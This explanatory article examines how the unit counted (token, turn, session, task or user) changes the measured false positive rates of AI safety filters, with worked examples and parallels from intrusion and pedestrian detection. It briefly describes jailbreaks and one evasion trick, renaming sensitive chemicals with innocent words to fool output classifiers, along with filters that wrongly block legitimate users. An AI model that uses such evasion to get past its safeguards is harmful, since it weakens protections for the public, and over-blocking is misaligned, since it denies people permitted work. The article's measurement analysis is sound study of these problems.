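# How the Unit of Analysis Changes the Measured Costs of AI Safety Filters

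## What safety filters do and how their mistakes are counted

A safety filter is an automated check that a company places around an AI model to stop dangerous requests and answers. Many of these filters are classifiers, which are AI systems that score how likely a text is to be harmful. The filter acts when the score passes a threshold. Every classifier lets some harmful material through and stops some harmless material. How often it stops harmless material is hard to express as a single number because it depends on what one counts.

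Two measurements of blocking in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, differ widely without conflicting. An agent is a model that works through a job by issuing commands, known as tool calls. In Claude Code's "auto mode", most commands run without the user's approval, and a classifier blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false positive rate (the share of harmless commands wrongly blocked) of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from the company's own employees. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at the business-software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block. The first rate is per command and the second is per session, and a long session gives the classifier many chances to block something. The Gusto figure also includes correct blocks and comes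 from different users.

### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

A company can train a model to decline dangerous requests, and the model then writes its refusal as an ordinary reply. The company can also run a classifier alongside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect a potentially harmful request or output during an interaction and block the response, whatever the main model would have written. For cybersecurity, OpenAI both trains models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs classifier-based monitors alongside them. Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring.

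Companies add the extra classifier to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes tests of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with classifiers added.

Trained refusals and classifier refusals look different in the logs, which affects any count of them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier refusal has a machine-readable label, the stop reason "refusal", while a trained refusal is plain text from the model without that label. A developer who counts labels therefore misses trained refusals, and a researcher who reads replies and marks the ones that decline will probably mix the two kinds. Tracking only error rates misses both, since even a classifier refusal returns the status code for success.

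Classifiers also differ in what they read. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, used an input classifier to read the prompt and an output classifier to read the reply. The output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. They made the change because attackers had got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless on its own. Their final system also uses a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text.

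The classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the commands an agent is about to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive rationalization cannot sway its decision. On Anthropic's Fable models, which carry the company's strictest filters, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and the latest message. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

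### What can follow a flag

A filter "flags" an item when the item's score passes the threshold. The effect on the user ranges from nothing to losing access to the model.

In the simplest case, the system refuses and the user sees a notice instead of an answer. If an output classifier flags a reply while the model is still writing it, the reply stops partway through. With Anthropic's API, refusals continue as long as the flagged turn remains in the conversation, so developers have to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the history.

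Fallback is a milder measure in which the system passes the flagged request to a less capable model to answer. Fable models currently hand biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5 and offensive-cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. OpenAI runs additional checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests. The user may face a delay, with an offer to retry on a faster and possibly less capable model, or see a message that the content can't be shown. A study that counts only refusals would miss the loss to a biologist whose question falls back to a weaker model.

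An agent's filter may block one action and leave the session running. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent, which looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most false positives in this setting result in a retry.

Some flags don't lead to a refusal. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, but the system as a whole refuses 0.05%. Counting the probe's flags as refusals would therefore overstate the burden on users by a factor of about 110.

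In severe cases, accumulated flags can lead to a restriction on the account. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews activity that has crossed certain thresholds, and it acknowledges that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger its systems. A mistaken restriction affects everything the person wanted to do with the model, including requests that no filter would have flagged.

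### Four outcomes and four rates

Each item that a filter judges falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Harmless** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful items that it passes.
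- Flag rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all items that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.

The same filter can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a filter reads a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 95 of the harmful ones and 500 of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate is 0.05%, its false negative rate is 5%, and its flag rate is about 0.06%. But its precision is only 16%, which means about five out of six flags are on harmless exchanges. Harmful exchanges are so rare here that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags.

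The flag rate is the easiest of the four to publish because it doesn't require deciding which flagged items were harmful. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a per-session flag rate that includes both correct and mistaken flags.

Companies do not always distinguish the flag rate from the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on live traffic for a month without letting it act (shadow deployment) and reported the resulting 0.05% as a flag rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. The difference is small on general chat traffic, where harmful requests are very rare, because false positives are a subset of flags and the flag rate is therefore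 a close upper bound on the false positive rate. The two rates could differ widely among professional penetration testers, whose daily work resembles an attack.

All of these figures except the flag rate also depend on where the evaluator draws the line between harmful and harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category as a safety margin. An evaluator who labels those requests harmless will find many more false positives than one who labels them harmful, even with the same filter and traffic.

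### Refusal rates and increases in refusals

A model behind a filter can refuse because the filter stepped in or because its own training led it to decline. A refusal rate for the whole system includes both. To isolate what the filter adds, researchers run the same items with and without it and subtract:

Increase in refusals = refusal rate with the filter − refusal rate without it

The best-known figure in this field is an increase in the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 conversations at random from traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The increase can be smaller than the filter's flag rate, because flagging a request that the model would have declined anyway adds no refusal. This distinction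 matters a good deal when the whole effect is a fraction of one percent, but little for a very strict filter such as the early prototype in the same paper, with which the system refused about 44% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless cite the 0.38% as a refusal rate and compare it with their own 0.05%, a difference that Anthropic's announcement describes as an 87% drop. This compares an increase (0.38%) with a flag rate (0.05%). The older filter also covered only chemical weapons, while the newer one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's own results allow a closer comparison. They include a production refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design, tuned to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. The newer filter also proved harder to break and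 needed far less compute to run, so the case for it does not depend on the 87% figure.

### Units of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever is counted once in the denominator of a rate. Seven units are in common use, and each suits a different decision.

| Unit | Definition | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word, the smallest step in which a language model reads and writes | An engineer needs token-level scores to choose where a streaming reply should stop. |
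| Turn | One message, from the user or from the model | Turn-level rates help a developer decide whether to accept a message as it arrives. |
| Exchange | A user message together with the model's reply | This unit suits setting the threshold of a filter that judges answers in the light of their questions. |
| Conversation, or session | All turns from opening a chat or agent run to closing it | A product team deciding on a release wants to know how many sessions the filter will interrupt. |
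| Action | One tool call by an agent, such as running a shell command | Per-action rates guide how strict to make a filter on an agent's commands. |
| Task | A piece of work that the user wants finished, which may take one turn or hundreds of actions | A customer choosing whether to rely on a filtered model cares about the share of tasks that still get done. |
| User | One person or account, over a stated period | Rates per user show a company who may need an exemption or a special access program. |

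Publications often use these units loosely. Cunningham and colleagues train their classifiers on labels for whole exchanges but report their deployment result as a proportion of "queries". Tasks are even harder to count, because one task can run over several sessions and a single session can include several tasks, so an analyst has to decide where each begins and ends. A rate per user means little without a stated time period, since the share of users who have ever been blocked can only grow.

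Units larger than a single filter decision, such as a session or a user, also need a rule for combining decisions. The usual rule is "at least one", which counts a session if the filter intervened at any point. This rule treats a session with one blocked command the same as a session with nineteen, and a user who retried without much trouble the same as one who gave up.

Two reports with the same denominator may still not be comparable, because their numerators may differ. One report may count first-stage flags, another may count final refusals, and a third may leave out fallbacks because the user did get an answer. Claude Code's two figures have this problem. Even if Gusto's logs yielded a rate per command, that rate would include every denial, while Anthropic's 0.4% covers only the mistaken ones. Vorwerck takes the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hinder legitimate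 tasks, but a count of denials can't show that legitimate tasks weren't hindered. Someone would have to review the blocked commands and judge which were harmless.

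## How one set of logs yields different error rates

A company that wants to know how often its filter stops harmless requests usually starts from a log of conversations and flags. An invented log shows how much the result depends on whether the company counts turns, conversations or users. The log contains 1,000 harmless conversations from 500 users. In 900 of them, the user asks one question and gets one reply, which makes two turns. The other 100 have 42 turns each, so the log has 1,800 + 4,200 = 6,000 turns. The filter flags 30 turns in 24 of the long conversations, which come from only six users. All 30 flags are false positives, since every conversation is harmless.

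Calculating rates per token, exchange or task requires a few more assumptions. Each turn is 500 tokens long, and the filter's score crosses the threshold on 300 tokens in total. No exchange contains two flagged turns. Each long conversation is an attempt at one task, and users abandon 12 of these tasks after a flag.

| Unit | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 300 | 3,000,000 | 0.01% |
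| Turn | 30 | 6,000 | 0.5% |
| Exchange | 30 | 3,000 | 1% |
| User | 6 | 500 | 1.2% |
| Conversation | 24 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Long task (abandoned) | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| Long conversation | 24 | 100 | 24% |

The rates range from 0.01% to 24%, and all of them are correct. The token rate is small mainly because its denominator is large, and it also depends on how long the turns are. If every turn doubled in length and the filter still reacted to the same 300 tokens, the token rate would halve, though no user would notice a difference in blocking.

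The task rate is the hardest to defend because users might have abandoned some of these 12 tasks anyway. An analyst could compare the 24 long conversations with a flag, 12 of which ended in an abandoned task, with the 76 without one. This comparison would still be rough, because sensitive or difficult tasks may be more likely both to trigger the filter and to be abandoned.

The rate per user is half the rate per conversation. Larger units, such as users, usually have higher rates, but here the same six people account for all the mistakes.

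### How a small rate compounds

Suppose a filter flags a harmless exchange with probability p. It then passes the exchange with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent of one another, the filter passes n exchanges in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore:

Probability of at least one flag in n exchanges = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for live traffic. With p = 0.05%, the formula gives the chance of at least one flag over 20 exchanges as 1 − 0.9995^20, or about 1%. The chance rises to 9.5% over 200 exchanges and reaches 50% after about 1,400. While n × p is small, the chance is close to n × p, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly doubles the chance of a flag.

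Assuming that flags are independent is convenient, and for small rates it gives a result close to the highest possible chance that a conversation is flagged. If every exchange has the same probability p of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in n exchanges is between p and n × p, however the flags depend on one another. For 20 exchanges at 0.05%, the range is 0.05% to 1%. The chance is lowest when the filter flags either every exchange in a conversation or none of them.

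The formula can also help check whether flags in the log are independent. At the average rate of 0.5% per turn, it predicts a flag in 1% of the two-turn conversations (nine) and 19% of the 42-turn ones (19). In the log, none of the short conversations and 24 of the long ones have a flag. If all turns were alike and independent, the chance of the filter passing all 1,800 turns in the short conversations would be about 1 in 8,000, so turns in long conversations must carry a higher risk. The filter flagged 30 of the 4,200 turns in long conversations, or 0.71%. At that rate, the formula predicts 26 long conversations with a flag, close to the actual 24.

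The flags are therefore nearly independent within long conversations, but they are concentrated among a few users. The 24 conversations involved six people. If they had belonged to randomly chosen users with two conversations each, they would have involved about 24.

### Why flags cluster, and what clustering does

Real filters tend to flag the same people repeatedly. Someone who works on viruses regularly uses virology terms, and a filter that flags those terms once will probably flag them again. A flagged passage can also stay in the conversation and trigger the filter on later turns, as happens with Anthropic's API until the developer removes the passage.

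OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from live traffic that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of emotional reliance on the model, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure how common the conversations are, not how often filters err, but per-user and per-message error rates are related in the same way. If the messages showing signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across users, the sevenfold difference between the two rates would mean that users send about seven messages a week on average. If users send more than that, these messages must be concentrated among fewer people. The ratio is approximate because the published rates are heavily rounded.

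The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe clustering. It draws each conversation's flag probability from a beta distribution and treats the turns within a conversation as independent given that probability. Atkinson and Schuckers (2004), in *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*, simulated data from this model because the errors of biometric devices, such as fingerprint readers, correlate within individuals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a similar model for language-model tests whose questions come in related groups.

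Two numbers define the model. One is the average flag probability, μ. The other is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the turns in one conversation are. At ρ = 0, all conversations have the same flag probability. At ρ = 1, the filter flags either every turn of a conversation or none. The parameters of the beta distribution are α = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and the chance that a conversation of n turns gets no flag is:

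β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next turn passes, given that all earlier turns passed. The factors rise because a conversation with no flags so far is probably one of the low-risk ones. With μ = 0.71% and ρ = 0.05, the chance of a flag is 0.71% on the first turn and falls to 0.23% by turn 42 if no earlier turn was flagged.

The table applies the model to 42-turn conversations. In every row, the filter makes an average of 30 mistaken flags per 100 conversations.

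| Correlation ρ | Conversations with at least one flag | Average flags in each of those conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 7% | 4.2 |

The 24 long conversations in the invented log correspond to a correlation of about 0.005. When flags cluster more strongly, fewer conversations are flagged, but each flagged conversation has more flags on average. A company that tracks only the share of conversations with a flag could therefore report an improvement when its filter makes as many mistakes as before but concentrates them on fewer people.

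Clustering lowers the rate of conversations with at least one flag, but it raises the rate of tasks that users can't finish even after retrying. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* notes that a system that allows three attempts wrongly rejects a person only if all three fail. If a filter flags 1% of harmless requests at random, three independent attempts will all fail one time in a million. But if the filter reacts to the topic, rewording the request may not help, and the share of requests that never get through could stay near 1%.

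A designer who wants to limit mistakes per conversation can avoid the compounding formula by setting the threshold on whole runs, as *E-valuator* (2025) does for monitoring agents. The method records the highest score in each run of a calibration set and places the threshold so that only a small share of these maximum scores exceed it. Because the maximum already reflects the run's length and any correlation between its steps, the method doesn't assume that steps are independent. The threshold must allow for chance, so with 1,000 calibration runs, a target of 1% false alarms and 95% confidence, at most four runs may exceed it, rather than the ten that 1% would allow. The guarantee also holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs, so a product whose users start working in longer sessions would need a new threshold.

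### Pooled and averaged rates

Even the rate per turn can be calculated in two ways. The pooled rate divides all flagged turns by all turns, which gives 30/6,000 = 0.5%. The other method calculates the share of flagged turns in each conversation and averages the 1,000 shares. Each flag is in a 42-turn conversation, so it adds 1/42 to that conversation's share. The shares add up to 30/42 = 0.71, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.07%, one-seventh of the pooled rate.

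The two rates differ because they weight conversations differently. The 100 long conversations are 10% of all conversations but contain 70% of the turns, so they get 70% of the weight in the pooled rate and 10% in the average. If the filter had instead flagged one turn in each of 30 short conversations, the pooled rate would still be 0.5%, but the average would be 1.5%, because one turn is half of a short conversation.

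Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe the same problem in online experiments at Microsoft. They call the average of per-cluster averages a "double average" and note that it usually differs from the pooled figure. The two differ systematically only when clusters behave differently, as they often do in practice.

The pooled rate suits an engineer who wants to know how many flags a given volume of traffic will produce, while the average better describes a typical conversation. For biometric systems, *Biometric Testing Best Practices* averages over users, because averaging over attempts would give more weight to heavy users and to people who need several attempts. Retries similarly give some users more weight in a filter's pooled rate. A user who rewords a blocked question five times and fails each time adds six flagged turns, while someone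 who gives up at once adds one.

Pooled rates can also change when the filter doesn't. Suppose the number of long conversations doubles to 200 the next month, and 24% of them still contain a flag. The pooled turn rate rises from 0.5% to 0.59%, and the share of all conversations with a flag rises from 2.4% to 4.4%. A manager who saw either increase might conclude that the filter had become stricter. Separate rates for short and long conversations would show that only the usage had changed.

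### Uncertainty in clustered data

Thirty flags in 6,000 turns may be too few to pin down the rate if the turns are not independent. The textbook standard error, √(0.005 × 0.995/6,000), or 0.09 percentage points, assumes independence. So does the "Rule of 30", a rule of thumb in biometrics by which 30 errors give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one, which here means between 0.35% and 0.65%. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one sample from each of 1,000.

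Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. The calculation sums the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them, so it accounts for errors that occur together. In the log, the natural cluster is the user. Suppose each of the six affected users had four long conversations and five flags, and the remaining long conversations all came from different people. At the average rate, 168 turns would produce 0.84 flags, so each of the six users is 4.16 flags above expectation. The squares of these six deviations sum to 104, and everyone else adds about four. The square root of 108 is 10.4, and dividing by 6,000 turns gives a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, nearly twice the textbook figure. The 90% interval widens to roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

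Even this interval is probably too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. The log has 500 users, but all the flags come from six of them, so the estimate would change noticeably if one of those six had not used the product that month.

The ratio between the clustered variance and the textbook variance is the design effect. For the log it is about 3.6, which means that the 6,000 turns contain about as much information on the flag rate as 1,700 independent turns would. When all clusters have the same size m, the design effect is:

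Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect rises from 1 at ρ = 0, where every turn counts in full, to m at ρ = 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation. Even a small correlation can greatly increase the standard error when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard error by 4% with ten observations per cluster, but makes it 3.3 times as large with 1,000. An agent session with 1,000 actions would be a cluster of that size.

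A formula by Kerry and Bland accounts for differences in conversation length. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses it in the form 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1), where m is the average cluster size and cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. The invented log has an average of six turns per conversation and a standard deviation of 12, so cv is 2 and the design effect is 1 + 29ρ. The simpler formula, which uses only the average length, would give 1 + 5ρ. The results differ because most turns belong to long conversations, so a randomly chosen turn comes from a conversation of 30 turns on average.

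Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic models was three times the textbook one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance, so anyone who publishes a false positive rate should also give the number of conversations and users behind it. A rate of 0.4% on 10,000 agent commands, for instance, means about 40 mistaken blocks, which is much stronger evidence if they come from 40 sessions than if they come from three.

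A test with no flags still leaves uncertainty about the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

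In the invented log, the 1,800 turns in short conversations produced no flags, which is compatible with any rate up to 0.17% per turn. A test set of 300 harmless prompts with no flags is compatible with a rate of 1%, and a filter with that rate would interrupt 18% of conversations with 20 independent exchanges. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need 6,000 independent harmless exchanges without a flag. If the prompts are variations on a few topics, the effective sample size is closer to the number of topics than to the number of prompts.

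### Rare misuse and precision

The log so far contains no misuse. Precision falls when misuse is rare, as in the earlier example of a million exchanges, and the size of the drop depends on the unit. With 100 times as much harmless traffic and the same pattern, the filter would flag 3,000 turns in 2,400 of the 100,000 conversations, involving 600 users. Suppose 100 other users also have one harmful conversation each. The filter catches 90 of these conversations and flags ten turns in each, all of them harmful.

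| Unit | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 900 | 3,000 | 23% |
| Conversation | 90 | 2,400 | 3.6% |
| User | 90 | 600 | 13% |

Most flags are false at every level, but precision varies by a factor of more than six. Precision is highest for turns because each harmful conversation the filter catches contributes ten flagged turns, while a harmless conversation with a flag contributes 1.25 on average. Precision is higher for users than for conversations because the filter wrongly flags the same people repeatedly. A reviewer who opened flagged conversations at random would read about 28 to find a harmful one. If the company restricted every flagged account, it would restrict 600 innocent users to stop 90 harmful ones.

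The general formula, with π for the share of items that are harmful, r for the share of harmful items that the filter catches and f for the false positive rate, is:

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When misuse is rare, half of all flags are false once the false positive rate, f, reaches about π × r, where π is the share of cases that are harmful and r is the share of those the filter catches. In the example, 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the filter catches 90% of them, so the false positive rate per conversation would have to fall from 2.4% to 0.09% for half the flagged conversations to be harmful. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection on computer networks.

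The same arithmetic distorts attempts to measure how common misuse is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels content to measure this. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are false, and the measured prevalence is almost double the true one. Missed violations can't offset this, because they can lower the measured prevalence by at most the 0.1% that was there. The paper adds that experts who reviewed the false positives usually found borderline material and rarely anything plainly benign. Whether some of these labels count as mistakes therefore depends on where the policy draws its line.

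A developer can easily believe that a filter's false positive rate is low enough without sufficient evidence. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes one author's newborn, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. The test had previously screened 13,000 newborns without a positive. Taken at face value, that record implied a false positive rate of zero and a 100% chance that the baby was ill. Using the rule of three's upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false positive rate, the chance was only 1.7%. The paper combined the record with a prior estimate of the test's error rate and arrived at 5.3%. The baby turned out to be healthy. Similarly, if a filter for very rare misuse raises no alarms in several thousand harmless conversations, that record isn't enough to tell whether its first alarm is probably right or almost certainly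 wrong.

Precision also depends on which harmless items the filter sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One of them has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random attacked run above a random clean one 88% of the time. When its threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs are attacked, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs are attacked, precision falls to 0.4%.

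That detector flags 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision would be about 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if all were hard negatives. A company that tests such a detector on everyday work and then sells it to security researchers should therefore expect about three times as many false alerts per real attack, even if attacks are no more common among the new customers.

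## Older detection systems whose error rates depended on the unit

Engineers argued about units of analysis long before AI companies put filters on chatbots. The disputes below concern systems that detect network intrusions, pedestrians in front of cars and AI-written student essays. In each field, people could reach different conclusions about the same detector depending on what they counted.

### Network intrusions

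An intrusion detection system watches a computer network or its logs and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared several such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's goal was a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) replied that DARPA still had to specify "0.1% of what".

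The 1998 evaluation scored sessions, which are single runs of traffic between two machines. McHugh argued that the right unit is whatever body of data a system uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. The false alarm rate should then be the number of false alarms divided by the number of decisions the system made on data without an attack. This unit differs between systems. A simple system that looks for suspicious patterns in each packet (a small block of network data) decides packet by packet, while one that follows a connection from start to finish decides once per session. A third kind follows sessions only for protocols that attackers can use and immediately dismisses every other packet, so its denominator includes both sessions and packets. If its developer removed those other packets beforehand, the system would raise the same alarms, but its false alarm rate would rise because the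 denominator would be smaller. McHugh asked whether that would be legitimate and left the question open.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated what share of alarms are real when attacks are rare. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, 66% of alarms are real. If the system catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 (DARPA's 0.1%), the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate, and cited studies of industrial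 plants in which operators lost faith in alarms at far lower levels of error.

The paper concludes that a system needs a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 per event. That figure depends on the ten-record event, and Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit in advance. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets about one false alarm a day. The same daily burden corresponds to very different rates in other units:

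| Unit | Units per day | Rate that gives one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Event of 10 records | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Session of 1,000 records | 1,000 | 0.1% |

DARPA's goal is therefore a hundred times too lax for events of ten records and about right for sessions of 1,000. McHugh reports that critics raised a similar objection to Axelsson, arguing that a system that examines only the relevant packets makes far fewer decisions and can tolerate a higher error rate on each. McHugh did not entirely reject this, but took it as further proof that evaluators had to choose the unit first.

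The 0.1% goal can also be checked against the operator's workload, for which Lincoln Laboratory set a ceiling of 100 alarms a day. In McHugh's example, a system makes a million decisions a day and finds one to five real intrusions, so its false alarm rate can be at most 0.0095% if it is to stay within the ceiling. A rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Axelsson, however, puts the DARPA test at 66,000 events a day, and 0.1% of those is 66 false alarms, which is within the ceiling.

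Lincoln Laboratory published its results as false alarms per day, the number the operator cares about. McHugh objected that this number depends on the amount of traffic as well as on the detector, so someone could produce any rate by changing the timestamps in the test data. McHugh estimated that the simulated air force base carried a few tens of kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. On networks with megabits of traffic per second, the same systems might raise 10 to 100 times as many false alarms a day.

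The daily measure came from word spotting, in which software searches recorded speech for particular words. Stephen Moshier, a founder of an early word-spotting company, told McHugh that the military customer believed its staff could handle alarms up to a certain average rate. Moshier called this "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals". McHugh accepted that workload is worth reporting, as long as evaluators also state how much traffic produced it.

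### Pedestrians in images

Many pedestrian detectors slide windows of various sizes across an image, and a classifier judges whether each window contains a person. The detector then merges nearby detections so that it reports each person once. Before 2009, most researchers tested only the classifier. They gave it cropped windows, some centered on pedestrians and others from images without any, and reported its false positives per window. They assumed that a detector that scored better on windows would also do better on whole images.

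*Pedestrian Detection: A Benchmark* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption by running published detectors on full images and counting false positives per image. The ranking of the detectors changed. *Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art* (Dollár and colleagues, 2012) reported a larger comparison. The table gives its results for ten detectors on a standard set of photographs, leaving out versions with known errors. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image.

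| Detector | Rank per window | Rank per image | Miss rate on full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HogLbp | 1 | 3 | 39% |
| Pls | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| PoseInv | 3 | 9 | 80% |
| FeatSynth | 4 | 2 | 31% |
| ChnFtrs | 5 | 1 | 22% |
| HikSvm | 6 | 5 | 43% |
| HOG | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| FtrMine | 8 | 7 | 58% |
| VJ | 9 | 8 | 72% |
| Shapelet | 10 | 10 | 82% |

A researcher who relied on window scores would have picked HogLbp over ChnFtrs, which missed far fewer pedestrians in practice, and would have ranked PoseInv third, although it missed four out of five pedestrians. The window scores were still somewhat informative, since the five detectors with the worst scores kept their order relative to one another. Most of the changes in rank were among the top-scoring detectors.

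Changing the denominator alone can't reorder detectors. If every detector scanned 50,000 windows per image and made errors at its tested rate, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would become five errors per image, and all the other rates would grow by the same factor. The ranking changed because testing on full images also changed the task. Full images contain windows that the cropped test left out, such as a window around a torso or one twice the size of the person in it, and detectors make mistakes on those. A detector can also miss a pedestrian who is slightly off-center in every window it scans. Merging also removes more false positives for some detectors than for others.

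The test's positive examples were cropped images and its negative ones were not, so a classifier could also score well by learning to recognize traces of the cropping at the edge of a window. Dollár and colleagues found this problem in two detectors, Shapelet and HikSvm, and both research groups acknowledged it. On full images, with one false positive allowed per image, the original Shapelet missed 85% of pedestrians and a corrected reimplementation missed 50%. According to the 2012 paper, the overfitting came to light only after tests on full images.

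The unit also affected which ideas looked promising. According to the 2012 evaluation, features that measure movement between video frames worked well on windows but seemed to add very little on full images. Researchers later had to modify the features before they helped a complete detector.

Researchers then switched from measuring errors per window to measuring them per image. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) dates the switch to 2009, and *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) also places it after that year's benchmark. Dollár and colleagues still consider windows useful for comparing classifiers in isolation. For cars they prefer errors per image, because a driver-assistance system can usually tolerate only a limited number of false positives per image, regardless of how many pedestrians are present. Testers of AI safety filters face a similar choice when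 they take single prompts out of conversations. The isolated prompts may be easier or harder to judge than the same prompts in context, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

### AI-written essays

Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, launched a detector of AI-written text in April 2023. It highlights sentences it classifies as AI-written and gives each document an overall percentage. Chechitelli (2023), the company's chief product officer, reported in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* a false positive rate of less than 1% for documents and around 4% for sentences.

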